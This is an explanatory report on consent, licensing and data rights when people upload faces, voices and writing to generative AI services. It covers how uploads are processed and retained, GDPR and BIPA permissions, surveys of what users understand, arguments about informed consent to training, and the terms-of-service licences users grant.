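# Consent and data rights when people upload their faces, voices and writing to generative AI

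## What happens to an upload, and which permissions it may need

Generative services are apps and websites that use an AI model to produce text, images, audio or video. An upload is anything a user gives such a service, including selfies, voice recordings, files and typed text. The provider needs the upload to fulfil the user's request. The provider may also keep the upload, let staff review it, or use it to train models, but permission to use it for the request does not automatically cover these other uses.

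In Europe, the main rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The United States has no comprehensive federal equivalent, so the rules there depend mostly on the provider's contract and state statutes. The law firm Finnegan ranks the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) as the strictest of these statutes for faces and voices. Copyright also matters in both places, because a selfie or a diary is somebody's work. Scraping, where a company gathers pictures and text from the open web, raises a separate problem because the people concerned never gave the company their material.

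### The path of ten selfies

A woman who needs a professional headshot might upload ten selfies to a headshot service and soon after download pictures of herself in a blazer she does not own.

Her photos first go to the provider's servers, and often to other companies' servers as well. According to HeadshotPro's *Compliance and Privacy*, the service keeps customers' photos on Cloudflare storage in Western Europe, with an encrypted backup in the United States, where its application servers also run. Proshoot, a competitor, sends photos to outside firms, including Modal and fal.ai, for AI processing, according to its *Privacy Policy*. Other personal details can accompany the photos. The *Data Processing Addendum* of Aragon AI, a third headshot service, lists age range, gender, hair type and body type.

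Software then turns each selfie into numbers. One set describes the whole picture in a compressed form that the image model can process. A second set may describe the face. *Training for Identity, Inference for Controllability* (Pang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a face-recognition model to extract the features that distinguish the person from others. The second set is legally sensitive because a numerical description that can be used to recognise someone is a face template, the kind of data that biometric statutes regulate. Providers take different positions on whether they handle biometric data. HeadshotPro says it handles photographs "as image data, not biometric data", because it does not process them to identify anyone. Aragon AI says face photos may count as biometric identifiers, depending on the law that applies. Before users upload a photo, Ageless, an app that estimates skin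 age, tells them in its *Biometric and AI Notice and Consent* that it will scan their facial geometry.

Now the service generates the headshot. Much of the published work uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains (Pang and colleagues take thirty steps). A text prompt such as "studio portrait, grey background" steers the process through a mechanism called cross-attention. To steer it with a face as well, a widely used design called IP-Adapter adds a second term:

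$$\text{guidance} = A_{\text{prompt}} + \lambda A_{\text{face}}$$

The first term is what the half-finished picture takes from the prompt, the second is what it takes from the features of the woman's face, and λ sets how strongly the face counts. At λ = 0 her selfies have no effect. The base model's parameters, the numbers fixed by its original training, do not change. Pang and colleagues trained their own face components beforehand on about 500,000 images, and generating a picture from her ten selfies does not change those components either.

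An older method does change the model itself. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) took a finished image model and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a small set of data, in this case three to five pictures of a single subject. Each picture had a caption like "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare string with almost no meaning. After about 1,000 training steps, which took roughly five minutes on one specialised chip, the model could use the string to generate pictures of that particular dog in a bucket or at the Acropolis. The thirty test subjects were objects and pets, but headshot services apply the method to people.

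Ruiz and colleagues also had to counter a side effect they call language drift. A model trained on a handful of pictures can start to treat the general word as a label for the specific subject, so that "dog" starts to mean the particular dog in the pictures. They countered this by mixing in about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs generated by the model itself. Ten selfies could similarly shift what a model produces when somebody asks for "a woman", which is one reason to keep personal fine-tuning separate from the model that everyone else uses.

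A service can customise a model for one customer and save the result as a separate file. With a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the file holds only a small set of adjustments, which the service loads on top of the shared model when the customer returns. Adobe does something similar for its custom image models, keeping what it calls "delta weights" in the customer organisation's own storage.

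Research has been moving away from per-person training, largely because it takes so much time and computing. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes a shift to "tuning-free" designs, and *Inject Where It Matters* (2026) explains that these designs extract features with a ready-made encoder and inject them into the model. *LoFA* (2025) reports that per-person training takes about an hour, while a system that predicts the LoRA file directly from a face photo takes 3.7 seconds. A service using such a system could truthfully say it had not trained on a customer's photos and still have made a personal set of weights from them. In *Your photos, kept safe and private*, HeadshotPro promises not to train or fine-tune on uploads and not to create a personal model of the customer's face.

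Providers may screen uploads and results for forbidden content. Aragon AI's *Terms of Service* ban pictures of minors and provide for automated or manual checks for illegal material. The company reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, as US law requires. Meta also checks that people who supply photos of themselves to improve their AI images are not uploading someone else's face (Meta, 2025). Its software turns those photos, and live photos from the initial set-up, into embeddings (lists of numbers that describe visual characteristics), compares the two sets, and deletes them within seconds. Because this check compares faces, it raises a biometric question of its own.

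A person may also look at the selfies. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to open user content for four reasons: investigating abuse or a security incident, providing support or troubleshooting, handling legal matters, and improving models. Users can opt out of the last. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects a selfie less than a typed question about tax, because a selfie can identify its owner without an account name.

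Services keep uploaded photos for very different lengths of time. Fotor deletes avatar photos within 24 hours of generation, Proshoot deletes uploads after seven days, and HeadshotPro deletes an individual customer's shoot after thirty. Aragon AI's business terms set a maximum of one year for face photos. These periods can mislead, because backups and models trained on the photos may be kept for longer. Under its *Privacy Policy*, one small headshot app deletes selfies after about 48 hours but keeps the LoRA file trained on them for as long as the account exists and the user has not withdrawn consent. HeadshotPro keeps backup data for a year, and if that includes photo backups, a selfie could remain there for many months after its deletion date. Google keeps chats that its reviewers have seen for up to three years, even when the user deletes them.

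The last possible step is training reuse, which means using uploads to train or improve a model for purposes beyond the result she asked for. HeadshotPro and Proshoot both rule it out. Aragon AI's data terms rule it out only for "general-purpose or foundation" models. If she had given the same selfies to ChatGPT, a general chatbot, OpenAI might have used them for training, depending on her settings. King and Saade (2026) report in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* that six major US developers all retrain on customer chats by default, and that this can include uploaded photos, voice recordings and documents.

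### Where a voice sample and a diary part ways

Suppose the woman speaks to Gemini's voice mode instead. Under Google's May 2026 notice, Google may train on the transcript, as with any typed chat, unless she opts out by turning off a setting called Keep Activity. Google uses the audio to improve its services only if she opts in. Gemini may also start recording a few seconds before it is activated, and a noise resembling "Hey Google" can activate it, so she may upload speech that she never meant to. If she turns on Voice Match, which uses a model of her voice, Google relies on her consent. BIPA covers voiceprints (numerical descriptions that can be used to recognise a speaker) as well as face scans.

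When someone uploads a private diary, the service breaks the text into short units, turns those into numbers and runs them through a language model. The diary does not pass through the face and voice software, and biometric statutes do not cover it. A diary is risky because of its content, since entries about illness are health data, a special category that the GDPR protects more strictly, and most diaries contain a lot about other people. A human reviewer can also learn a great deal from a diary without any technical skill.

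Small differences in how she uploads the diary matter more than they do for the selfies. If she adds it to a notebook in Gemini as a source file, it does not go directly into training Google's generative models, but it can if she attaches the same file to an ordinary chat with Keep Activity on. Giving feedback can also change how the diary is used. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a user who has opted out of training but clicks thumbs-up on a reply may release the entire conversation for training, which here would include the diary.

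### Editing a photo and training on it

To edit a photo, a service runs it through a model whose parameters stay fixed and returns the result to the user. During training, however, the software measures the error between the model's output and the photo, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. *DreamBooth* measures this error as the squared difference between the reconstructed image and the real one. The model, shaped partly by the photo, can still be used after the file is gone. In some cases a model can also reproduce items from its training data, which is known as memorisation.

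Personal fine-tuning shares features with both fulfilling a customer's request and training a shared model. It is technically training, but it serves the customer's own order and can produce a separate file that the provider is able to delete. Training a shared model serves the provider and its other users, and no one can remove a customer's contribution from that model by deleting a file.

Google's legal reasoning tracks this difference. For users under European or British law, Google bases image editing on the performance of its contract with the user and model improvement on legitimate interest, a GDPR ground that allows some uses without consent. It bases Voice Match and training on audio recordings on consent. The same selfie in the same chat can therefore rest on one ground at the moment of editing and on another when Google selects it for training. (Google has revised the notice since,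 in October 2026.)

### Four permissions that look alike

A single click on "I agree" may be meant to deliver four different things.

Consent is the oldest of these permissions and the most demanding. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, trace its history in medicine, from ancient advice that doctors should hide most things from the patient to a modern standard under which the patient must be informed, act voluntarily and have the capacity to decide. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp gave the idea its best-known form in 1986. They defined informed consent as an autonomous authorisation, in which a person who substantially understands a proposal, and is not controlled by others, intentionally authorises someone to carry it out. They distinguished this from consent in an institutional sense, which only has to satisfy the hospital's or the law's rules. A patient who signs a valid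 form thinking it is a receipt has consented in the institutional sense but has not authorised anything. Much of the trouble with online consent is that people can likewise satisfy the rules without giving autonomous authorisation.

The GDPR tries to narrow it. Article 4(11) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, by a statement or a clear affirmative action. For the woman with the selfies, the conditions come to roughly this:

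- Freely given: she can refuse without penalty. Article 7 tells regulators and courts to look hard at any service that makes a contract conditional on consent to something the contract does not need. A headshot does not need general training.
- Specific: she can agree to the headshot and decline the training, because separate purposes need separate agreement.
- Informed: she knows at least who will use the photos and for what.
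- Unambiguous: she does something to agree. Silence and a pre-ticked box do not count.

Article 7 also requires the provider to be able to prove consent, to keep the request in plain language and distinct from other contract matters, and to make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. Withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. Argil, an avatar service, describes a process that follows this pattern, in which it asks for consent at the face feature itself and lets users who refuse still use the parts of the service that need no face data.

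A licence is permission, granted in a contract, to copy or use material that the user still owns. Under Aragon AI's *Terms of Service*, she keeps her copyright but grants a worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable licence that covers, among other things, reproducing and distributing her photos. By contrast, she can withdraw consent under the GDPR at any time. The licence and the consent may also have to come from different people. If a friend took one of the ten pictures, the friend probably holds the copyright and must grant the licence, but any consent concerning her face must still come from her.

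Under notice with an opt-out, the provider announces a use and proceeds unless the user objects. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations this way. Its opt-out covers only new conversations, so a user who opts out in March does not withdraw the selfies she uploaded in January. This arrangement cannot count as consent under the GDPR, because inaction is not agreement, so a company that uses it needs another legal basis. American law is more permissive. Knowing Machines' *When I use GenAI products like ChatGPT, can they collect my data?* describes a click on "I Accept" as constructive consent (consent that the law infers from conduct) and notes that courts have enforced such terms even though they do little to protect users.

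The fourth permission is the written release in biometric statutes. As Knowing Machines summarise BIPA, before a company collects biometric data it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what specific purpose and for how long, and obtain a written release. Acceptance of general terms that never mention a face scan is a poor substitute. BIPA's trigger also differs from the GDPR's. According to HeyGen's *Biometric Information Privacy Notice*, BIPA explicitly lists a "scan of hand or face geometry", while the GDPR's special protection depends on processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely.

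"Release" can also mean giving up the right to sue, which is easy to confuse with a release under BIPA, which permits the collection of a face scan. Meta uses this second meaning in the terms for its photo check, where users "waive and release" any claim that the check violates BIPA.

### Which step might need which

The GDPR does not always require consent. If the woman orders a headshot, the provider can usually process her photos because it must do so to fulfil the order. The table covers the case where she is an adult, buys the service for herself and uploads only pictures of her own face.

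| Step | Permission it might need |
|---|---|
| Transmission and storage | A narrow licence to copy the files. In Europe the order itself usually suffices for the personal data. |
| Conversion into numbers | A written release in Illinois if the software scans her face geometry. Explicit consent in Europe if the purpose is to identify her. |
| Generation | A licence to make altered versions of her photos. |
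| Fine-tuning on her photos alone | The same as for conversion and generation. Separate consent is the safer course if the provider keeps the personal model after delivery. |
| Safety filtering | Notice, normally with no opt-out. A release or explicit consent if the check compares faces. |
| Human review | Notice. An opt-out, or consent, where the review serves to improve models. |
| Retention | Notice of the period. Under BIPA she must have it in writing before she signs the release. |
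| General training | Consent, or notice with an opt-out where the law accepts it, and a licence wide enough to cover the copying. A release as well if training involves a face scan. |

If her employer ordered the headshots, HeadshotPro treats the employer as the party that decides how the photos are used. It keeps the selfies for as long as the employer keeps the shoot, unless an administrator turns on automatic deletion. Aragon AI requires the employer to promise that it has obtained every necessary consent from staff. But under the company's *Customer Terms of Service*, the contract for team accounts, the customer "expressly consents" to the use of its data to train and fine-tune AI models. Aragon AI's data addendum bars general-purpose training on face photos and takes precedence for personal data, so her selfies are probably protected from that use. Still, whoever set up the account gave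 the consent in the team contract, and under the GDPR's definition only the woman herself can consent to the use of her face.

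## Informed consent: what users understand when they upload

Faden and Beauchamp's definition of informed consent requires substantial understanding. The woman with the ten selfies would need to know, at least roughly, that the provider may keep them, let staff look at them and use them to train a shared model, and that deleting the files will not undo the training. Researchers have asked chatbot users about these points, but they have much less often asked people who use headshot, avatar or voice-cloning apps. *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025) draws on interviews with 20 voice actors about synthetic copies of their voices, but people who sell their voices for a living probably think harder about consent than someone trying out an app. Most of the evidence therefore concerns general chatbots, which also accept photos, recordings and files.

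### Agreeing without reading

Doubts about online consent are older than generative AI. For a 2016 experiment reported in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invented a social network called NameDrop and invited people to join it. The participants were 543 undergraduates in a communications class, according to Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*. An abstract on the website of the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing "quick join". Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it, and readers of the terms of service spent an average of 51 seconds. The terms let the company share data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and claimed the user's first-born child as payment, but 98% of participants missed these clauses.

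Older people behaved much like the students who signed up for a website in a study, though the students may have been unusually careless. When Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the experiment with 500 adults aged 50 and over, 77.6% agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. In Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*, the 83% accepted terms that claimed a kidney or an eyeball.

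Still, people who skip a privacy policy can know what a company does with data. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 British chatbot users and found that about a quarter had learned from blogs or forums how developers handle personal data. Half of that group had never read the privacy policy. Nobody could have learned about NameDrop that way, because it had no reputation or press coverage. The experiment shows that clicking to agree is poor evidence of knowledge, but researchers have to ask users of real services to find out how much they know.

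### Training and the opt-out

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) is the largest survey to ask users directly what they understand. It screened a nearly representative sample of 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Just over half (53.8%) did not know that their input could be used to improve a model, 35.8% knew, and 10.5% believed that it did not happen. Most (76.5%) were unsure whether they could opt out, and 14.1% knew that they could. Among those who used chatbots in their leisure time, 28% had uploaded images, and 26% never removed sensitive details from what they entered.

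Malki and colleagues surveyed people who used a chatbot at least once a month. The invitation did not mention privacy, to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. Of the respondents, 75.8% said they had already considered that a company might train its models on users' chats, but only 28.9% knew they could opt out, and 7.1% (fifteen people) had done so.

Both surveys recruited British users through the same paid platform, Prolific, so the gap between 36% and 76% probably comes from the questions. Malki and colleagues found in a pilot that some people did not know what model training was, so they opened the survey with a definition. They later described a scenario and asked whether respondents had thought of it before. It is easy to say yes to an idea that somebody has just explained. Malki and colleagues suspect that many respondents vaguely pictured a company using data to improve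 its app. Their figures on worry fit that reading. Only 9% were quite or very concerned about training, the lowest share for any of the ten scenarios, while 42% were that concerned about an attacker forcing a chatbot to reveal other users' data. Such an attacker can extract memorised training data, so a person who understood the connection would have some reason to worry about both.

People who turn to chatbots for emotional support rarely use the opt-out either. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 14% of the participants who saw a training opt-out had used one in an earlier emotional conversation. Participants also said they would be substantially less willing to use a chatbot with a training opt-out than one with a delete function. The most common reason was confusion about how training works, and some also felt betrayed. Although an opt-out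 gives users more control, it probably put these participants off because it was how they found out about the training. If so, providers have little commercial reason to make the opt-out prominent.

Users can also misjudge how much data they share. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a trial of a panel that had people deal with private details in their prompts before sending them. One participant said it had "opened my eyes to how much data I was feeding the chatbots". Seven participants reported becoming more cautious, but they were speaking to the researchers who had just shown them the tool, which may have influenced their answers.

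### Beliefs about deletion

Deleting chats was the most common precaution in the survey by Malki and colleagues, taken by 31.3% of respondents, but many people misunderstood what it does. The researchers showed respondents mock-up settings screens and asked what would happen, and when, if they pressed "delete all chats". About 88% expected the company to erase the chats permanently at once or within days, whereas OpenAI's standard period is 30 days. More seriously, 43% expected deletion to remove what the model had learned from their chats, again at once or within days, and 36% expected this of opting out of training, though neither control does this.

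Even deleted chats can stay on OpenAI's servers. *Position* (2025) reports that a federal court order in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI required the company to preserve user data indefinitely, overriding its 30-day deletion schedule for ordinary customers. No user could have foreseen this from the settings screen, and OpenAI could hardly have done so when it wrote its policy.

Many chatbots now have a memory, which stores facts about the user across conversations. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested whether commercial systems still leaked personal details after a complete deletion. In one set-up, the leakage was 26.7% for ChatGPT, 0.6% for Claude and zero for Gemini. In another, it was 14.5% for ChatGPT, 4.9% for Gemini and 18.1% for the companion app Replika. ChatGPT's leaks included sexual orientation and relationship status, and Replika's included mental health. A user who believes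 that deletion is complete may therefore be nearly right about one service and quite wrong about another, even though their delete buttons look much the same.

Some users are unsure how to delete their conversations. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with 18 women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. All of them were uncertain about some part of what companies do with data. Their ideas for deleting a conversation included closing the browser and asking the chatbot to delete it, and the woman who suggested a typed command doubted that it would work. In another interview study, *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), one participant wanted an independent party to verify that companies delete conversations as promised, which is reasonable given the *FORGETMENOT*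 results.

### Confidentiality and payment

Private diaries often contain things people would tell a therapist, and some users assume that chatbots have the same duties as therapists. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 American adults in August and September 2024 who used general chatbots for mental health support at least monthly. Seven believed that the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the US law on medical privacy, covered their conversations. HIPAA binds certain healthcare providers and their business associates, and most chatbot companies are neither. One participant, who recalled signing confidentiality papers with her therapists, supposed that ChatGPT's terms also promised confidentiality, saying "I assume that's on what I click to agree and submit". *Engagement-Optimized Care*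 (2026) notes that the protections of clinical care do not apply to these chats and that a court can subpoena them.

Seven of the 21 participants held this belief, but the sample can't reliably show what share of Americans hold it. Even if it had been random, the result would be compatible with a true figure anywhere between about 15% and 57%. The participants were Prolific members who volunteered for a paid video interview, a group that Kwesi and colleagues expect to be younger and better with technology than most people. Interviews like these can show that a misconception exists and how people arrive at it. Several participants assumed that because the information was sensitive, there must be a law protecting it. That seems a natural mistake, and one that a longer privacy policy would not correct. Thirteen of the 21 said they never read such policies.

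More careful users face a different problem, because what they know about a company's data policies can go out of date. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* used Claude for anything to do with mental health because they thought Anthropic protected data better than OpenAI. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would train on consumer chats unless users opted out, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025).

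The nearest evidence on whether people think paying keeps their data out of training comes from online platforms, not chatbots. *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?* (2026) asked people both whether an ad-free subscription should reduce data collection and whether it does. The published percentages imply that about 175 respondents thought it should and about 44 thought it does. If chatbot subscribers reason the same way, most of them think paying should protect their data but don't believe it does. In practice, the protection depends on the plan. *Position* notes that enterprise customers get strong protections, including agreements that the provider will retain none of their data, and adds that people who cannot afford premium plans must accept training to get access. This is overstated for ChatGPT, where free users can also opt out. The important distinction there is between business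 and personal accounts, because training is the default for personal accounts, including paid ones.

### Conversations made public by mistake

Surveys record what people say they know. Two episodes in 2025 showed misunderstanding in what people did.

Meta launched a stand-alone app for its chatbot that April, with a public feed called Discover. Conversations stayed private unless users pressed a share button and then posted them. By June, reporters were finding posts in the feed about illnesses, legal troubles and family quarrels, some with home addresses and many under recognisable account names. ChatGPT users could create a link to send a conversation to a friend, and if they also ticked a box to make it "discoverable", search engines could list it. At the end of July, reporters found thousands of these conversations through Google, including some about mental health and work disputes.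 OpenAI withdrew the option within days and conceded that it had made accidental sharing too easy.

We can't tell from a feed what anyone intended, and some of those posts were surely deliberate or jokes, but it is hard to believe that people meant to publish their medical questions beside their names. These users did more than most forms of online consent require. They took a positive step on a screen devoted to sharing, rather than staying silent or leaving a pre-ticked box alone, and in ChatGPT's case they ticked a box about discoverability. By Faden and Beauchamp's standard, many of them still authorised nothing, because they thought they were saving a chat or sending it to one person. Yet the consequence, that strangers would be able to read the chat, was simple and much easier to picture than training.

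*What Users Ask, Policies Miss* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied privacy concerns that people raised on Reddit without a researcher's prompting. It extracted 4,994 concerns from 1,531 threads in the communities of five large chatbot providers, compared them with the providers' current policies, and found 3,137 gaps. Half were faults in the policies, such as vague wording or no mention of a particular AI feature. The other half lay with users, mostly through lack of awareness (40.7% of all gaps). Open distrust of the company made up only about 9%. That would suggest that clearer policies could solve at most half of the problem.

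However, the 40.7% is a share of gaps and does not measure the share of users who are ill-informed. People post when something puzzles or angers them, and those who understand their settings have no reason to. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gathered 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI for *Move Fast and Mend Things*, and they add that Reddit over-represents young, male, American and highly educated people. The Reddit figures may therefore understate confusion among everyone else, though nobody has tested this.

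### What German Meta users wanted

Users can know that a company plans to train AI on their data without agreeing to it, as a survey from Germany shows. According to the Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), Meta planned to train its models on the public data of adult European users of Facebook and Instagram from 27 May 2025. Users could object, but Meta did not ask for their agreement. On 14 May, the Austrian group noyb sent Meta a letter accusing it of breaking EU law, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025). It then commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Almost 75% had heard of Meta's plans, and 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training, noyb (2025) reports. Another 66% actively opposed it, according to MLex's *Meta's AI training opposed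 by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025).

noyb campaigns and litigates against Meta, and it published these numbers to use in that dispute. It needed them because the law on legitimate interest asks what users reasonably expect, and a court in Cologne had held that users could expect training on anything they entered from 26 June 2024 onwards, as Taylor Wessing (2025) reports. The wording matters too. Few people would say that they want a company to use their data, and some of them would still accept it in return for a free service. Yet the awareness figure does not obviously help noyb, which gives some reason to trust it. After a year of press coverage and formal notices, most of these users had heard of the training, a much better result than the British survey of 2024 found. It did not make them agree. Meta's opt-out would have counted everyone who failed to object as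 available for training, including any of the 66% who never found the form.

### Can consent to training be informed at all?

All of this evidence concerns what people happen to know, and better notices might improve it. Some authors think the trouble lies deeper. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that "informed consent becomes impossible" with generative AI because of what they call the scope problem. In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

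1. Consent is valid only if the person can understand what they are agreeing to, including what is likely to come of it.
2. When a provider trains a generative model on an upload, the upload adds to a general ability to produce new content, including content that resembles the person.
3. Nobody can foresee what the model will produce. Developers cannot fully explain its outputs, most people could not follow the explanation if there were one, and the possible outputs are too many to list.
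4. A notice cannot tell people what nobody knows.
5. Therefore nobody can give informed consent to training, however well the provider words the request.

When a voice actor records speech for audiobooks, someone could use the resulting model to endorse a politician or spread hatred in the actor's voice, which the actor never agreed to. People who hand over shopping data or a diary also do not know what a company can deduce from it. The American retailer Target used purchases such as vitamins and unscented products to work out which customers were pregnant, and its advertisements revealed one teenager's pregnancy before her father knew.

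Premise 2 is largely right, though it covers very different cases. A model built to reproduce one person's voice directly threatens that person, while ten selfies among millions of pictures will usually leave no recognisable trace of the woman in them. Premises 1 and 3 are the problem, because they use different ideas of what a person has to foresee. Nobody can predict a model's particular outputs, but ordinary informed consent has never required that kind of foresight. A surgical patient consents knowing the kinds of complication and their rough likelihood, without knowing which, if any, will occur. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes an informed person as someone with enough information and understanding to decide about taking part. The voice actor can be informed by that measure. Once she knows that a voice model can be made to say anything,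 she knows the most important fact about it, and she can refuse or insist on a contract that restricts its use.

Medical research is a closer comparison because participants agree to uses that nobody has thought of yet. About half a million volunteers gave UK Biobank their samples and health records for research in general, including studies that scientists would design decades later. Under Recital 33 of the GDPR, people can consent to whole areas of scientific research, because researchers often cannot name every purpose when they collect data. If such consent is valid, consent to AI training cannot be invalid just because future uses are unknown.

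Defenders of this practice distinguish broad consent from blind consent. Volunteers who give broad consent do not know what the future studies will be, but they do know the limits: the work will concern health, a committee will review requests for access, and volunteers can withdraw. People who consent blindly accept whatever the recipient decides to do. Pistilli and Trevelin come close to this distinction at the end of their chapter, where they discuss a proposal that Catherine Flick developed from the work of Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill. On this view, people who consent waive some normal expectations, such as the expectation that a stranger will not cut them open. They have to know which expectations they are waiving, but they need not foresee everything that follows. This requirement is weaker than premise 1, and a provider could meet it.

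Few generative AI providers obtain broad consent. A notice that permits training "to improve our services" barely limits the kind of model or its uses, and no independent committee reviews how engineers use the uploads. Nor can a company simply rely on Recital 33 of the GDPR, which covers scientific research carried out to recognised ethical standards. A request for broad consent might tell a woman uploading selfies that they would help train an image model, that the company would block attempts to generate her face, that there is a small chance of the model reproducing one of her pictures, and that she could withdraw before training began but not afterwards. She could understand all of that in a minute. Inferences are harder to disclose, because a list of what a company might deduce from someone's diary would be long and speculative. But a provider could promise not to draw conclusions about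 health, which would give the diarist a limit to rely on.

Pistilli and Trevelin call their second argument the autonomy trap. A person who agrees to training on her data may help build systems that later restrict her, such as a lending model that puts her in a risk category and limits her access to credit. They describe the danger fairly, but it does not show that her consent was invalid. People often freely limit their later options, for instance by signing a mortgage or an employment contract. The danger is a reason to regulate lending models, whether or not people agreed to the training.

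Some users know quite well what they are giving and think the exchange worthwhile, which is a more practical objection to the impossibility claim. In the study by Kwesi and colleagues, eleven participants took no steps to protect their privacy, and seven of them acknowledged possible harm but put immediate relief first. Five wanted to contribute, and one woman hoped that her data would be used in training because it might spare other people what she had been through. She understood the use and wanted it, so her authorisation was about as clear as any given on a consent form.

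Some people will also sell their chats. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers paid 300 users $5 each for their ChatGPT conversations, plus small sums for uploaded files and other records. They collected more than 125,000 conversations, at roughly a cent apiece. The sellers knew the buyer, the purpose and the price. But *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that 82% of 300 American ChatGPT users regarded chat data as sensitive or highly sensitive, and that respondents would not give up personal data for premium features. Neither result shows what people in general would accept. The sellers had answered an advertisement offering money for data, so the sample excludes people who would never sell. The survey respondents were considering a hypothetical bargain, so they gave up nothing by refusing it.

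People can also understand what they are giving up when they upload and still have little choice. Ten of the 21 people whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed said that professional help was too expensive or otherwise out of reach. Five of the eleven interviewees who took no precautions were resigned, and one of them said, "I can't stop it anyway". The blind and low-vision people in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025) upload photos so that an app can tell them whether a flat number or a child is visible before they post the picture. They expose the photo to a company to hide a detail from everyone else, and the older alternative was to ask a relative.

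A few people evidently do give informed consent to training, so it is too strong to claim that nobody can. Good evidence supports the weaker claim that most users of today's services have not given it. A provider that trains by default cannot tell which users have, because the woman who hoped to help others, the man who had given up, and the participant who thought HIPAA protected her all left the same setting switched on.

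## Terms of service: what users accept and what they license

Under contract law, agreement depends mostly on outward signs, such as a click, and people are bound by terms they accepted without reading. A provider can therefore rely on its contract with all its users, even if it cannot tell which of them gave informed consent.

### How a click makes a contract

American courts generally enforce online terms only if the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the user did something to show agreement. In *Massel v. Successfulmatch.com* (2025), a man accused the dating site Millionaire Match of collecting and disclosing biometric information in breach of BIPA. The trial judge let the case stay in court. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sent it to arbitration (a private hearing that replaces a lawsuit) because the man had accepted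 an arbitration clause when he created his account. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Mandates Arbitration in Millionaire Match Case* (2025), the decision centred on whether the notice was conspicuous enough.

Whether terms bind a user can depend more on the layout of the sign-up page than on the content of the terms. Courts normally enforce terms when the user clicks an "I agree" button next to a visible link to them, but often refuse when the link is in small grey type at the foot of a page and nobody has to click it. In *Kroskey v. Elevate Labs, LLC* (2025), the Northern District of California cites a "principle of knowing consent" that applies equally to online and other contracts. Despite its name, the principle requires fair notice that terms exist but doesn't require users to know what is in them. Faden and Beauchamp would call this consent in the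 institutional sense.

### What a writer licenses with three chapters

Suppose a woman asks xAI's chatbot Grok to tighten the dialogue in three chapters of a novel that she has shown to nobody. Under xAI's consumer *Terms of Service*, she keeps ownership of the text and grants the company a licence to it. The last phrase in the table comes from the fuller copy in ConductAtlas' *xAI Terms of Service*.

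| Wording | What it means for the chapters |
|---|---|
| "you retain your ownership rights" | She keeps the copyright and can still sell the novel. |
| "as between you and xAI" | The clause settles ownership only between the two of them. It decides nothing about a co-author's share. |
| "irrevocable" | She cannot cancel the licence by deleting the chat or closing her account. |
| "perpetual" | The licence has no end date, although US copyright law lets authors terminate most licences they grant after 35 years. |
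| "transferable" | xAI can hand the licence to another company, such as a buyer of the business. |
| "sublicensable" | xAI can let others use the chapters, from a cloud host to a commercial partner. |
| "royalty-free" | xAI owes her nothing, however it uses them. |
| "use, copy, store" | Grok could not process the text without this. |
| "modify", "make derivative works of" | This covers the edit she asked for. It also covers a translation or a sequel. |
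| "publish", "display in public forums" | xAI may put the chapters in front of readers before she does. |
| "aggregate" | xAI may combine them with other people's writing, for example in a training set. |
| "for any purpose" | The purposes listed afterwards, such as improving products, are only examples. |

xAI now files this version among its previous terms, but similar wording is in force elsewhere. The social network X, which offers Grok to its users, has had new terms since 15 January 2026. They expressly count prompts and outputs as licensed content, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, and they allow X to publish that content or train AI models on it. The headline describes what the licence permits, which is different from evidence that X publishes private chats.

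The clause does not make the licence exclusive, so the novelist can still look for a publisher. But publishers usually want exclusive rights and a promise that nobody else holds any. She could not truthfully make that promise, because the licence allows xAI to print her novel, even though it probably never will. Under US law, a written, signed non-exclusive licence survives a later sale of the copyright, and a click can count as a signature, so xAI could keep its licence even after she sold the copyright to a publisher.

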